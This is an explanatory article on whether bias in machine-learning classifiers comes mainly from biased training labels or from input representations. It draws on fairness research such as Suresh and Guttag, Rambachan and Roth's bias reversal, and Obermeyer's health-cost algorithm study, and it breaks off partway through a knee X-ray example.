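# Does bias in a learned model come mainly from its training labels or from its input representations?

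## What do "biased labels" and "biased representations" mean?

Algorithmic bias is the tendency of a computer model to treat some groups of people worse than others without good reason. Many of the models at issue are classifiers, programs that learn from past examples to sort new cases (job applications, loan requests, X-rays) into categories. Two explanations for a biased classifier are common. The first is that the examples carried unfair answers, which the model learned accurately. The second is that the model relied on descriptions of people that worked badly for some groups, even if the answers were sound. The two problems need different fixes. Researchers have also used the key terms loosely, so people who agree on the facts can appear to disagree.

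### The parts of a classifier

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes an invented hiring case in which someone trains a model on résumés and the ratings people gave them, then finds that it rates far fewer women than men as suitable.

The inputs are the information the lab has about an applicant, such as a résumé, a cover letter and transcripts. A model needs this information as numbers, and the numbers that the final predictor receives are the applicant's representation. A person may choose the features, such as years of laboratory experience, or a neural network may convert the text into an embedding, a long list of numbers in which similar documents get similar values. Islev, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, used embeddings for 1,112 applications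 to a master's programme in public policy. They kept 250 numbers for each of four kinds of document and added some structured data, for a total of about 1,000 numbers per applicant.

Each old case also has a recorded label, the answer that the model learns to predict. In the lab's files, this is the staff rating or a note of whether the lab hired the person. Training searches for the function from representations to labels that minimises the loss, a formula that penalises wrong predictions (often squared error). The resulting function gives every new applicant a score, and a threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does, so it should be higher if a bad hire would harm the lab more than missing a good one. The final decision can differ from the classifier's output, since a manager may interview someone whom the model rejected.

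The representation often comes from a general model that a technology company has pretrained on broad data. The lab then fine-tunes that model, which means training it further on labelled data for one task. Bias transfer occurs when the pretrained model's bias passes into the resulting task model. Chat systems also use a reward model, whose recorded labels are judgements of which of two responses is better. The reward model learns from these judgements, and developers then use its scores to train the language model.

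### What the label stands in for

The lab wants good technicians, so its true target, the quantity the designer actually cares about, is how good a technician someone would be. The true target is often unavailable. Islev and colleagues point out that "success" in a job is ambiguous, and that an employer typically observes it only for the people it hired. The lab therefore uses old ratings as a substitute.

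Label bias is a difference between the recorded label and the true target that varies systematically by group. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2025), in *Bias-Aware Mislabeling Detection via Decoupled Confident Learning*, define it similarly, as systematic error against gold-standard labels that leaves some social groups with worse labels than others. If raters misjudge everyone at random, the errors average out, and with enough data the model approaches the one that correct ratings would have produced. Suresh and Guttag (2019) make this point in an earlier version of their framework, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*. But if raters mark women down by a point on average, more data from the same raters only makes the model's estimate of the unfair rating more precise.

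Let $Y$ be the true target, $Y'$ the recorded label and $A$ the group. Numerical labels are biased when the average error $E[Y'-Y \mid A=a]$ differs between groups. To create such an error, Islev and colleagues treated admissions officers' scores, which run from 4 to 20, as the truth. They added a random amount averaging $b$ to each man's score and subtracted a random amount with the same average from each woman's, with $b$ ranging from 0 to 2.5. At $b=1$ the labels favour men by an average of two points. For yes-or-no labels, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, use a flip rate, the share of positive cases in the disadvantaged group whose label they change to negative.

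Label bias can arise in two ways. In the first, a biased judge distorts the labels. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* assumes that unbiased labels exist but are unobserved, and that an agent who is trying to be accurate but is biased against certain groups overwrites them. The lab's raters fit this description. In the second, the label accurately records the wrong quantity. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) gives the example of arrest used as a proxy for criminal behaviour. Another example is health spending used as a proxy for medical need. *A Causal Perspective on Label Bias* locates the danger in proxies whose relationship to the unmeasured truth differs between subgroups. A proxy that was equally poor for everyone would mostly reduce accuracy.

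### What the representation carries

Representation bias is a fault in how a case is encoded for the model, and it takes two forms. The representation may contain less useful information about one group than about others. For example, a count of unbroken years of employment reveals little about the skills of people who took time off to raise children. The representation may also link group membership to unrelated traits, as in the word embeddings that Suresh and Guttag describe, where "nurse" is close to words for women and "engineer" is close to words for men.

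Group encoding is a separate property. It is how well one can predict group membership from the representation. Islev and colleagues left gender out of their inputs, yet a simple linear model recovered it from the embeddings with an AUC of 99.6%. (AUC, the area under the curve, is here the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen woman as more likely to be a woman than a randomly chosen man; guessing gives 50%.) Such predictions are possible because of proxy features, which are inputs that correlate with the group. First names are a strong proxy for gender. The textbook chapter *Classification* gives a weaker example, visits to the website Pinterest, which correlated slightly with being female. Because many weak signals can add up to an accurate prediction, as the chapter explains, deleting the gender column does little to keep gender out of the representation.

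Strong group encoding is a fault only if the prediction uses the information improperly. According to the same chapter, the right medication sometimes depends on race for legitimate reasons. A counterfactual audit tests for improper use by changing only the signs of group membership in a case and measuring how much the prediction changes. The method comes from experiments in which researchers sent employers identical résumés under names such as Lakisha or Emily and counted the callbacks. Islev and colleagues swapped names, pronouns, titles and other gendered cues in the application files, then compared the scores.

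In this literature, "representation" can also mean how many cases a group has in the data. Suresh and Guttag use "representation bias" in this sense, as do Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues (2019) in *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning*. Both papers give the example of ImageNet, an image collection in which about 45% of the pictures come from the United States and 1% from China. "Underrepresentation" is a clearer name for this. A 2019 paper by De-Arteaga and others, which Suresh and Guttag cite, has "semantic representation bias" in its title, but uses "representation" to refer to encoding. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) uses the term in a third way. It tests for "representational bias" by checking whether an uneven distribution of hard cases explains a gap between age groups.

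This confusion can lead people to misread results. Ceccon and colleagues trained a model on a census dataset to predict who earns more than $50,000, and measured how much more often it correctly identified high-earning men than high-earning women. The gap was initially 0.08. Removing 80% of the women from the training data left it at 0.09, while flipping 80% of the high-earning women's labels raised it to 0.52. The size of the effect varied a good deal, and on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, neither change made a significant difference. Someone could report the census result as "labels matter and representation doesn't". That would be right if "representation" meant the number of women in the data, but the result doesn't show whether the features describe women well.

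### Where each fault enters

Suresh and Guttag write the whole pipeline as a chain of functions. The function $s$ draws a sample from the population, $r$ turns people's real characteristics into measured features, and $t$ turns the true target into a recorded label. Training then produces the predictor $f$. Underrepresentation is a fault in $s$, label bias is a fault in $t$, and representation bias is a fault in $r$, if we count any network that computes an embedding as part of $r$.

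Collecting more data changes only $s$. Suresh and Guttag compare their hiring example with a model that misses heart attacks in women because it was trained on too few such cases. Adding records of women with heart attacks improves the medical model, but adding women's résumés rated by the same people does not change the hiring model.

Some bias comes from training itself. Mehrabi and colleagues use "algorithmic bias" only for bias the algorithm adds that was not in the input data. Suresh and Guttag's similar term, "learning bias", covers modelling choices that widen disparities. One of their examples is training with differential privacy, which limits what a model can reveal about any individual in its data. It also reduces the influence of rare cases, so the model does worse on them.

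Their framework has seven sources of harm in all. Beyond representation bias (in the headcount sense) and learning bias there are:

- historical bias, where accurate data describe an unjust world
- measurement bias, where features or labels are poor proxies
- aggregation bias, where one model serves groups that need different ones
- evaluation bias, where the test data do not resemble the people the model will serve
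- deployment bias, where people use a model for something other than its purpose

Measurement bias covers both $r$ and $t$, so much of the dispute between labels and representations falls within just one of the seven categories. This may be part of why general taxonomies have not settled the dispute.

### Measuring the disparity

The four measures below quantify how biased a classifier is. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced two of them and criticised a third in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. In the formulas, $\hat{Y}=1$ means the classifier accepts an applicant, $S$ is the score (read as a probability), and $a$ and $b$ are any two groups.

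| Measure | Condition | Needs a label? |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b)$ | No |
| Equal opportunity | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=b)$ | Yes |
| Equalized odds | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=b)$ for $y=0$ and $y=1$ | Yes |
| Calibration by group | $P(Y=1 \mid S=s, A=a) = s$ for every score $s$ and group $a$ | Yes |

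Demographic parity requires equal acceptance rates across groups. Hardt and colleagues object that a firm could meet it by choosing qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, and that it rules out even a perfect predictor if the groups differ in their share of qualified people. Equal opportunity requires that qualified applicants have the same chance of acceptance in every group (equal true positive rates). Equalized odds also requires this for unqualified applicants (equal false positive rates). Calibration by group means that, within each group, 70% of applicants who score 0.7, for example, turn out to be qualified.

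These conditions conflict. Suppose a classifier accepts 80% of suitable applicants and 20% of unsuitable ones in both groups, so that equalized odds holds. If half of one group is suitable, 80% of the people accepted from that group are suitable. If only a fifth of the other group is suitable, only 50% of the people accepted from it are, so a "yes" implies a different chance of being suitable in each group. *Classification* proves that, outside degenerate cases, a score cannot satisfy both equalized odds and calibration by group when the groups have different rates of suitability. Failure on one measure is therefore weak evidence about what caused it.

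The last column of the table matters more here. The $Y$ in those formulas should be the true target, but evaluators usually have only the recorded label. Suppose there are 100 men and 100 women, and 50 people in each group are suitable. Raters recognise all 50 suitable men but only 30 of the suitable women, and make no other mistakes. A model that reproduces the ratings exactly will pass equal opportunity, equalized odds and calibration when an auditor checks it against the ratings, even though it accepts 100% of the suitable men and only 60% of the suitable women. There is a gap in demographic parity, 50% against 30%, because that measure uses no label. But the gap would be the same if only 30 of the women were suitable, so it can't be used to identify the cause.

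Hardt and colleagues warned that the measurement of the target might itself be biased, and *Classification* says that meeting an error-rate criterion on an inadequate target "does no good". *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) observes that proposed remedies still typically overlook bias in the labels. Flawed labels hid a disparity in the hiring example, but they can also exaggerate a real one. The medical segmentation study mentioned above scored one model, which outlines tumours in scans, against two sets of labels. The gap to the disadvantage of younger patients was 0.0559 on the lower-quality labels and 0.0399 on the better ones.

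### A question that evidence can answer

Amazon once built an internal hiring tool that penalised résumés containing terms like "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The usual explanation is that past hiring decisions were biased and the tool copied them. Islev and colleagues suggest another explanation. If the representation left out job-relevant features that correlate with gender, the tool could have used gendered words as proxies for those features, and so penalised them even if the labels were fair. We can't tell from the penalty alone which explanation is right.

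An experiment could separate the effects of labels and representations. Let $D(\text{labels}, \text{representation})$ be the disparity of a model trained with a given pair, measured either against the true target or with a counterfactual audit. The central question is then how much $D$ falls when only the labels are corrected, and how much it falls when only the representation is repaired. The two reductions need not add up to the original disparity. If a model discriminates only when the labels are biased and the representation reveals gender, removing either condition could eliminate the whole gap, and each would look like the main cause.

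In a neural network, it is hard to change the labels without also changing the representation. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports that when one group's labels were corrupted more heavily, the network's internal features separated the groups more sharply, so the labels had partly shaped the representation. Retraining a whole network on better labels therefore changes both the labels and the representation. Freezing the representation and refitting only the final predictor gives a cleaner comparison.

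## Why does an accurate classifier reproduce the bias in its labels?

A classifier can treat one group unfairly even if its representation is sound and its training goes perfectly. Training rewards a model for matching the recorded labels. If those labels understate how many people in one group are qualified, the model that matches them best will too.

### What training estimates

Take all the applicants who share one representation $x$, and let $q = P(Y'=1 \mid x)$ be the share of them whose recorded label is positive. The model cannot tell these applicants apart, so it gives them all the same score $p$. Under squared error, its average loss on them is

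$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The second term on the right does not depend on $p$, so the loss is smallest when $p=q$. Log loss, the other common choice for classifiers, averages $-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$ and is also smallest at $p=q$. *Bias In, Bias Out* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) states the general result for squared loss, that the best predictor is the average outcome among people with the given features.

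The true target $Y$ appears nowhere in this calculation. It comes in only through the way the labels arose:

$$P(Y'=1\mid x) = P(Y=1\mid x)\,P(Y'=1\mid Y=1,x) + P(Y=0\mid x)\,P(Y'=1\mid Y=0,x).$$

Suppose $x$ reveals which group an applicant belongs to, and the raters never pass anyone unqualified. The last term is then zero, and the score is the share of applicants who are qualified multiplied by the share of qualified applicants whom the raters recognise. If the raters recognise a smaller share of the qualified applicants in one group, that group's scores fall in proportion. A more flexible model doesn't correct this, because it only brings $p$ closer to $q$.

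Developers usually check a model by holding back part of the data and measuring accuracy on it. This exposes a model that has memorised its training cases, but not label bias, because the same raters labelled the held-back data. A model that corrected for the raters' bias would disagree with those labels more often and score lower.

### An example with two groups

Suppose a company gives applicants a skills test, marks each applicant "high" or "low", and has reviewers pass or fail them. In both group A and group B, 80% of the applicants marked "high" are qualified. The reviewers pass every qualified applicant from group A, 60% of the qualified applicants from group B, and nobody who is unqualified. The company then trains a model on each applicant's test mark and group, using the reviewers' verdicts as labels.

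For applicants marked "high", the model learns a probability of 0.80 in group A and $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$ in group B. With a threshold of 0.5, it accepts all of these As and rejects all of these Bs. Rejecting the Bs is right 52% of the time according to the recorded labels, but only 20% of the time according to the truth. If the groups are the same size, the model compares with a policy of accepting everyone marked "high" as follows:

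| Rule for applicants marked "high" | Accuracy on recorded labels | Accuracy on the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Accept A, reject B | 66% | 50% |
| Accept both | 64% | 80% |

A developer who chose between these rules by held-out accuracy would pick the first, which is two points more accurate on the recorded labels but thirty points less accurate on the true labels.

If the reviewers had passed 63% of the qualified Bs, the model would have given Bs a score of 0.504 and accepted them all. Because of the threshold, a small change in the reviewers' behaviour can determine whether the model excludes every B or shows no visible disparity. As would still score higher, though, so a company with few places that accepted the highest scorers first would take the As before the Bs.

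Suppose the company removes group from the inputs, the groups are equal in size and nothing else reveals membership. Applicants marked "high" now form a single pool, in which the reviewers passed 80% of the As and 48% of the Bs. The model learns the average, 0.64, and accepts both groups. The labels are as biased as before and everyone's score is too low, but the disparity between the groups is gone. So the loss argument also depends on the representation, because a model can reproduce a bias against a group only to the extent that its inputs distinguish that group. In practice they often do. Islev and colleagues, for example, recovered gender almost perfectly from application essays.

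Fairness measures computed from the recorded labels can also miss the bias, as with the raters who overlooked suitable women. In *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias*, Hinnefeld, Cooman and colleagues (2018) tested six measures on data they had deliberately biased. They started with scores estimating how likely each of about 130,000 people in the United States was to sign up for a state agency's services, and treated those scores as the truth. An unbiased label was positive if the score was 0.5 or above. To bias the labels, they lowered the cut-off to 0.3 for white people and raised it to 0.7 for Black people.

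In one experiment, researchers kept only the white people in the dataset and reassigned race at random, so that the two groups had equal shares of truly positive people. Most of the six bias measures then detected the label bias the researchers had added. In the original data, where 12% of Black people and 54% of white people were truly positive, most of the measures barely changed when label bias was added. All six also showed significant bias in the original data before the researchers altered it.

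### What the argument assumes about the truth

In the example, we know who was actually qualified. A real company would see only that its reviewers passed 80% of one group and 48% of the other, so it would need a further assumption about who was qualified to call the labels biased. The main sources of the argument make different assumptions.

*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) explains how data mining can discriminate without anyone intending it. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015) had already presented the core of the argument to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, that a computer "necessarily takes its training examples as ground truth". If an employer has consistently rejected people with degrees from women's colleges or historically black colleges, a model trained on those decisions can learn to reject women and Black applicants.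 If managers have rated disabled workers below colleagues who did equally good work, a model trained on those ratings will learn that disabled workers perform worse.

These examples assume that there is a fact about how well someone works, and that the employer's assessment departs from it. They do not assume that all groups perform equally well on average. Barocas and Selbst make a weaker claim about the earlier step of defining a "good" employee. They argue that reasonable people disagree about the definition and that each one affects protected groups differently. There may then be no single true target against which to call a label biased, and the employer has made a choice that it should defend.

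Their account of US employment law also suggests how a biased model could survive a legal challenge. An employer can defend a selection procedure by showing that it predicts important elements of job performance. If performance is measured by the managers' biased ratings, a model that copies them will look well validated.

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) formalizes the distinction between what is true of people and what is recorded about them. Its construct space contains people as they really are with respect to the task, with a distance that measures how similar any two of them are. The observed space contains measurements of those people, and the decision space contains the outcomes. In college admissions, an applicant's perseverance belongs to the construct space and a score on a perseverance questionnaire belongs to the observed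 space.

Under one definition, a measurement is structurally biased when it distorts the distances between groups much more than the distances within them. The ratio of average between-group distortion to average within-group distortion must exceed a chosen limit. Random error that affects everyone alike does not produce a high ratio.

The original paper applies the construct space to features, so it is mostly about the representation. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) applies it to labels, with rearrest as a proxy for crimes that defendants commit while on bail.

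Nobody can observe the construct space directly, so Friedler and colleagues set out two assumptions a designer might make about it. Under "What you see is what you get", measurement preserves distances up to a small error. Under "We're all equal", the groups have nearly the same distribution in the construct space. The company's pass rates are consistent with both assumptions. If the first is true, fewer Bs are qualified and the model is right to score them lower. If the second is true, the reviewers overlooked qualified Bs, recognising them only $0.48/0.80 = 60\%$ as often as qualified As.

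The choice affects the remedy. Friedler and colleagues prove that giving the groups similar outcomes guarantees non-discrimination if "we're all equal" is true. If the groups differ, the same policy gives the better-qualified group worse decisions than it merits. They add that a designer may adopt "we're all equal" as a policy, on the ground that differences due to bad schools, say, should not count against applicants. That position is coherent, but it makes the claim that a label is biased partly a moral judgement, which no measurement of applicants could settle.

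Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue with examples from health care that algorithms trained on a mismeasured proxy can reproduce and scale up racial bias, and that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others. Mullainathan, in *Two Stories of Race and Algorithms*, describes an algorithm that selects patients for extra care by predicting their cost. Its cost predictions were well calibrated by race, but Black patients had less access to care and so cost less. At the score for automatic enrolment, they had more chronic illnesses than white patients.

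This argument requires a second measurement, such as a count of chronic conditions, that tracks the true target more fairly than the label does. Because it compares patients with the same score, it holds even if Black and white patients are not equally ill on average. This makes it the easiest version of the argument to test and, where such a measurement exists, the most convincing. Many employers have no such measurement for the applicants they rejected.

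The second measurement also needs scrutiny. Li and colleagues point out that an instrument can be biased even when no prejudiced person is judging and the quantity it is meant to measure is the right one. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, missed dangerously low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. A model trained on those readings would learn the same error.

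### Why more data can worsen the result

In a small sample, chance can hide the bias in the labels. If the company has verdicts on only ten Bs marked "high", there is roughly a one-in-three chance that the reviewers passed more than half of them. A model fitted to those ten would then accept Bs, correctly. With 10,000 verdicts that chance is close to zero, so the model estimates a pass rate of about 0.48 and rejects Bs.

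In *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, Li and colleagues tested what happens as labels accumulate in active learning, in which a program chooses the cases for people to label next. Some versions are designed to improve fairness. One of these, fair active learning, prioritizes cases on which the current model is uncertain and cases predicted to shrink the gap between groups.

Their first dataset was census data on who earns more than $50,000, which about a third of the men and a tenth of the women did. The researchers imagined a true target, such as the income people deserve for their skills, that men and women would meet at equal rates. To simulate it, they changed randomly chosen women's labels from negative to positive until the women's rate matched the men's. The program trained on the original labels, starting with five women and five men, with a budget of 200. The researchers then scored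 each model against both sets of labels, averaging over ten random splits of the data.

Measured against the recorded labels, the model was more accurate for women than for men, and extra data narrowed the gap. Measured against the simulated truth, it was less accurate for women, and extra data widened the gap. The true positive rate was also higher for women at first when measured against the recorded labels, but the two groups' rates became equal after about 80 new cases. Against the simulated truth, the rate started lower for women and the gap grew.

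The model looked more accurate for women, the group it was harming, because a model can match most women's recorded labels by rejecting them. Only about a tenth of women have a positive label, so a model that rejected all of them would be about 90% accurate on those labels. Against the simulated truth, the same model would be correct about two-thirds of the time.

This can cause an attempt to correct bias to target the wrong group. Another of the methods, adaptive sampling, repeatedly checks which group the model performs worse on and collects more data on that group. With these labels, it would identify men as the disadvantaged group. The recorded labels also made the comparison of the five collection methods misleading. Simple uncertainty sampling, which selects the cases the model is least certain about and ignores fairness, appeared to be the fairest of the five when measured against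 the recorded labels but was the least fair when measured against the simulated truth.

The second dataset contained 1,471 Twitter posts for training a classifier to detect offensive language. About ten crowd workers had judged each post. The researchers used the verdict of whichever worker was most biased against African American English as the recorded label. They treated an earlier majority vote, by workers who had been told to consider context rather than particular words, as the truth. As the program collected more labels, the accuracy gap between dialects shrank towards zero when measured against the recorded labels but grew when measured against the majority vote.

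The design of both experiments favours a large effect. The researchers built the equal rates into the census data by hand and chose the worst available labeller for each tweet. Their better labels for the tweets may also contain some bias, which would instead make the effect look smaller. The results show that the measured gap and the real gap can move in opposite directions, but give little evidence of how often that happens.

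### When prejudice makes a model favour the group

Rambachan and Roth show that, under some conditions, a model treats a group more favourably the more prejudiced the people who produced its training data were against that group. They call this bias reversal. The common summary of the argument, "bias in, bias out", is therefore too broad.

The main example is a police officer who decides which pedestrians to search for contraband. The officer sees things that never enter the records, such as how a person behaves, and searches anyone whose risk seems high enough. The officer is prejudiced in the sense that they require a lower level of risk to search Black people. The records show whether a search found anything, but they don't cover people the officer did not search.

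Suppose a set of Black pedestrians look identical in the records, but the officer can see that a third of them have a 10% chance of carrying contraband, a third have a 30% chance and a third have a 50% chance. The table shows what a model would learn about this set from each of three possible labels.

| Officer's bar for a search | Label: contraband found (searched people only) | Label: officer searched (everyone) | Label: searched and contraband found (everyone) |
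|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (the bar for white people) | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| 20% | 40% | 67% | 27% |
| None (searches everyone) | 30% | 100% | 30% |

An unprejudiced officer searches only the riskiest third of this set of Black pedestrians. Half of those searches find something, so the model greatly overestimates the risk of the whole set, which is 30% on average. A prejudiced officer also searches lower-risk people in the set. Those searches succeed less often, which brings the model's estimate down towards 30%. Its estimate for white people does not change. Police who used the model to search anyone with a predicted risk above 45% would search this set of Black pedestrians if the data came from the unprejudiced officer, but not if it came from either of the prejudiced ones.

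The general proof follows the same reasoning. Let $\mu_x$ be the average risk of Black people with record $x$, and let $U^*$ be how far a person's risk, as the officer sees it, lies above or below that average. Let $c$ be the bar for white people and $\tau$ the amount by which the officer lowers it for Black people. The model's prediction for Black people with record $x$ is

$$\mu_x + E[\,U^* \mid U^* \ge c-\tau-\mu_x\,].$$

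Raising $\tau$ lowers the bar inside the brackets, and the average of everyone above a lower bar cannot be higher.

The reversal also occurs when prejudice keeps people out of the data. Suppose a hiring manager demands more of Black applicants than of white applicants. The Black applicants who are hired will tend to be unusually strong in ways that the records omit. A model trained on employees' productivity will then overestimate other Black applicants with similar records and recommend more of them than if the manager had been fair. Rambachan and Roth note that the predictions become less accurate as the manager becomes more prejudiced, but the error helps the people whom the manager disfavoured.

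The loss argument still holds, because the model still learns the average label among the cases in its training data. In the reversal, prejudice determines which cases those are, but each label correctly records whether a search found contraband. In the A and B example and the other two columns of the table, prejudice determines the labels themselves. In those two columns, the model's estimate rises with the officer's prejudice. Rambachan and Roth prove that a model inherits the bias if its label is the human decision, or if the analyst fills in "no contraband" for everyone the officer did not search. They mention that the first practice is common in hiring software and the second in some medical applications.

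The reversal has further conditions. The outcome must be recorded fairly, which rules out officers who plant evidence on Black people or ignore it on white people. The officer's prejudice must consist of setting a different bar for searching each group. Under some technical assumptions, the reversal still holds if the officer makes random errors of judgement, but Rambachan and Roth warn that stereotypes, or judgements that are noisier for one group, could lead to different conclusions. The decision-maker must also know something that is missing from the representation. If the records distinguished the three kinds of pedestrian in the table, the model could learn the correct risk for each kind the officer had searched, whatever bar the officer used.

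Rambachan and Roth checked the mechanism on records of over 350,000 searches from New York City's stop-and-frisk programme between 2008 and 2013. They hid the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the models, and simulated different degrees of prejudice by varying which half of the searches they deleted. As the simulated prejudice grew, a model trained on whether the remaining searches found contraband placed fewer Black people in the riskier half, while models trained on the other two labels placed more of them there. The simulation shows that the effect is large enough to appear in realistic data, but not that real officers' prejudice works this way, because the researchers imposed the prejudice as a shift in the threshold for searching someone.

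The effect of removing race from the inputs depends on how well the other features identify race. If they identify it perfectly, the reversal still occurs, so a representation that reveals a person's group can benefit that group. Rambachan and Roth show that if the features identify race only partly, the gap between groups can move in either direction, depending on whether the people at the margin of being searched resemble the average Black person or the average white person in the records.

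Employers may not choose the label that produces the reversal, even when they have the outcomes to train on. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022) models a firm choosing between an algorithm that reverses the prejudice in its data and one that passes it on. The firm does better on average with the reversing algorithm when discrimination is low, but above a certain level of discrimination it does better over time with the one that passes the prejudice on.

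## What happened when models were given a different label?

If a model is biased because of its labels, retraining it on better labels with the same inputs should reduce the bias. Researchers can test this with label errors they add themselves, as Ceccon and colleagues did when they flipped women's labels, but then the researchers decide how bad the labels are. Swapping one real label for another shows how much the choice of label matters in practice. The most thorough tests of this kind come from health care.

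### Health costs and health needs

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra appointments and dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to decide who should get them. By industry estimates, such algorithms score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of them, the cost-predicting algorithm in Mullainathan's example. They used data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

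The algorithm's inputs came from a year of insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and detailed costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the programme, and doctors considered anyone above the 55th.

The algorithm looked fair when judged by its own label, cost, but not when judged by patients' health. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same score. These readings are a useful second check because a count of conditions depends on what doctors have diagnosed.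 The scores understated Black patients' health needs because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way on the hospital's data, changing only the label. One predicted total cost, one avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% for risk, using data held back from training.

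| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. That group then accounted for less of the hospital's spending and more of its patients' illness. The lower share of spending is a drawback only if the programme is meant to find expensive patients. Using avoidable cost as the label, which is still an amount of money, raised the Black share by more than half as much as using chronic conditions did. This is probably because Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits.

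A trial with the algorithm's manufacturer measured bias more directly than the Black share of the top group does, since we don't know what that share ought to be. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the sample, inputs and training process the same, but replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. Because the new label still included cost, we can't tell from the trial how much of the remaining 16% a label based only on health would have removed.

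People often quote a larger figure from the same paper, that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure came from a simulation, not a retrained model. The researchers swapped healthier white patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The swap used patients' actual health, which a model has to predict.

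Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, but their judgement undid little of the bias in the scores. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced a group that was 18.3% Black, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 26.9%.

### A cleaner comparison on the same records

Obermeyer and colleagues also released synthetic records, which imitate the statistical patterns of the real ones without exposing any patient. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 48,784 of these records to compare two linear models with the same inputs. One learned to predict cost and the other learned to predict the number of chronic conditions. They converted both models' outputs into a predicted number of conditions to compare the errors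 directly.

The model trained on cost underestimated the number of conditions patients had by about 0.60 more for Black patients than for white patients. The average patient had 1.35 conditions. For the model trained on health, the difference was 0.13. The improvement came from the label alone, because the inputs were fixed columns of data rather than features learned by a network.

The remaining 0.13 is an error against the label the model was trained to predict, so the inputs, or the simple form of the model, failed to capture the full difference between Black and white patients' numbers of conditions. But the interval around the estimate runs from 0.01 to 0.25, so the true figure could be close to zero.

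Modenesi and colleagues also checked where the errors fell by grouping patients whose records were similar in the ways that predict illness. They converted the original commercial score to the same scale and found it almost exactly right on average. But it underestimated illness by 0.78 conditions in one group, patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, and overestimated it in the healthier groups. About half of Black patients' records were in the underestimated group, compared with a third of white patients' records. Part of the racial gap therefore arose because the score underestimated serious illness in both races, and Black patients were more often seriously ill. Within that group, there was also a gap of 0.61 conditions between Black and white patients. When they audited the health-trained model, they detected neither kind of error in any group.

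Changing the label also removed a disparity between women and men, which was not the focus of the original study. The model trained on cost overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, and the model trained on health showed no such gap. Someone who checked the cost label only for racial bias would have missed this.

This reanalysis checks the original result but does not replicate it in a new population, because the synthetic records imitate those of the same hospital. Like the original experiment, it uses the number of diagnosed conditions as both the new label and the main standard for judging that label. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the health-trained model will underestimate their needs and the audit will not detect the error.

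### Knee X-rays and patients' pain

An expert's judgement can be a poor label too. Radiologists rate the severity of knee osteoarthritis from X-rays on a scale from 0 to 4, called the Kellgren–Lawrence grade. Its creators developed it decades ago in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or the grade may overlook physical damage that is more common in Black patients.

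In 2021, researchers tested these explanations by training a neural network on the same kind of X-ray with a different label, the pain that patients reported in that knee on a scale of 0 to 100. They used 25,049 X-rays for training and development, and tested the network on 1,295 other patients. On average, Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients'. The researchers then asked how much of this gap was left between patients with equally severe X-rays, and the answer depended on who or what rated the severity:

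| Measure of severity | Remaining racial gap in pain | Share of the gap accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 points | – |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| Network trained on reported pain | 6.1 points | 43% |

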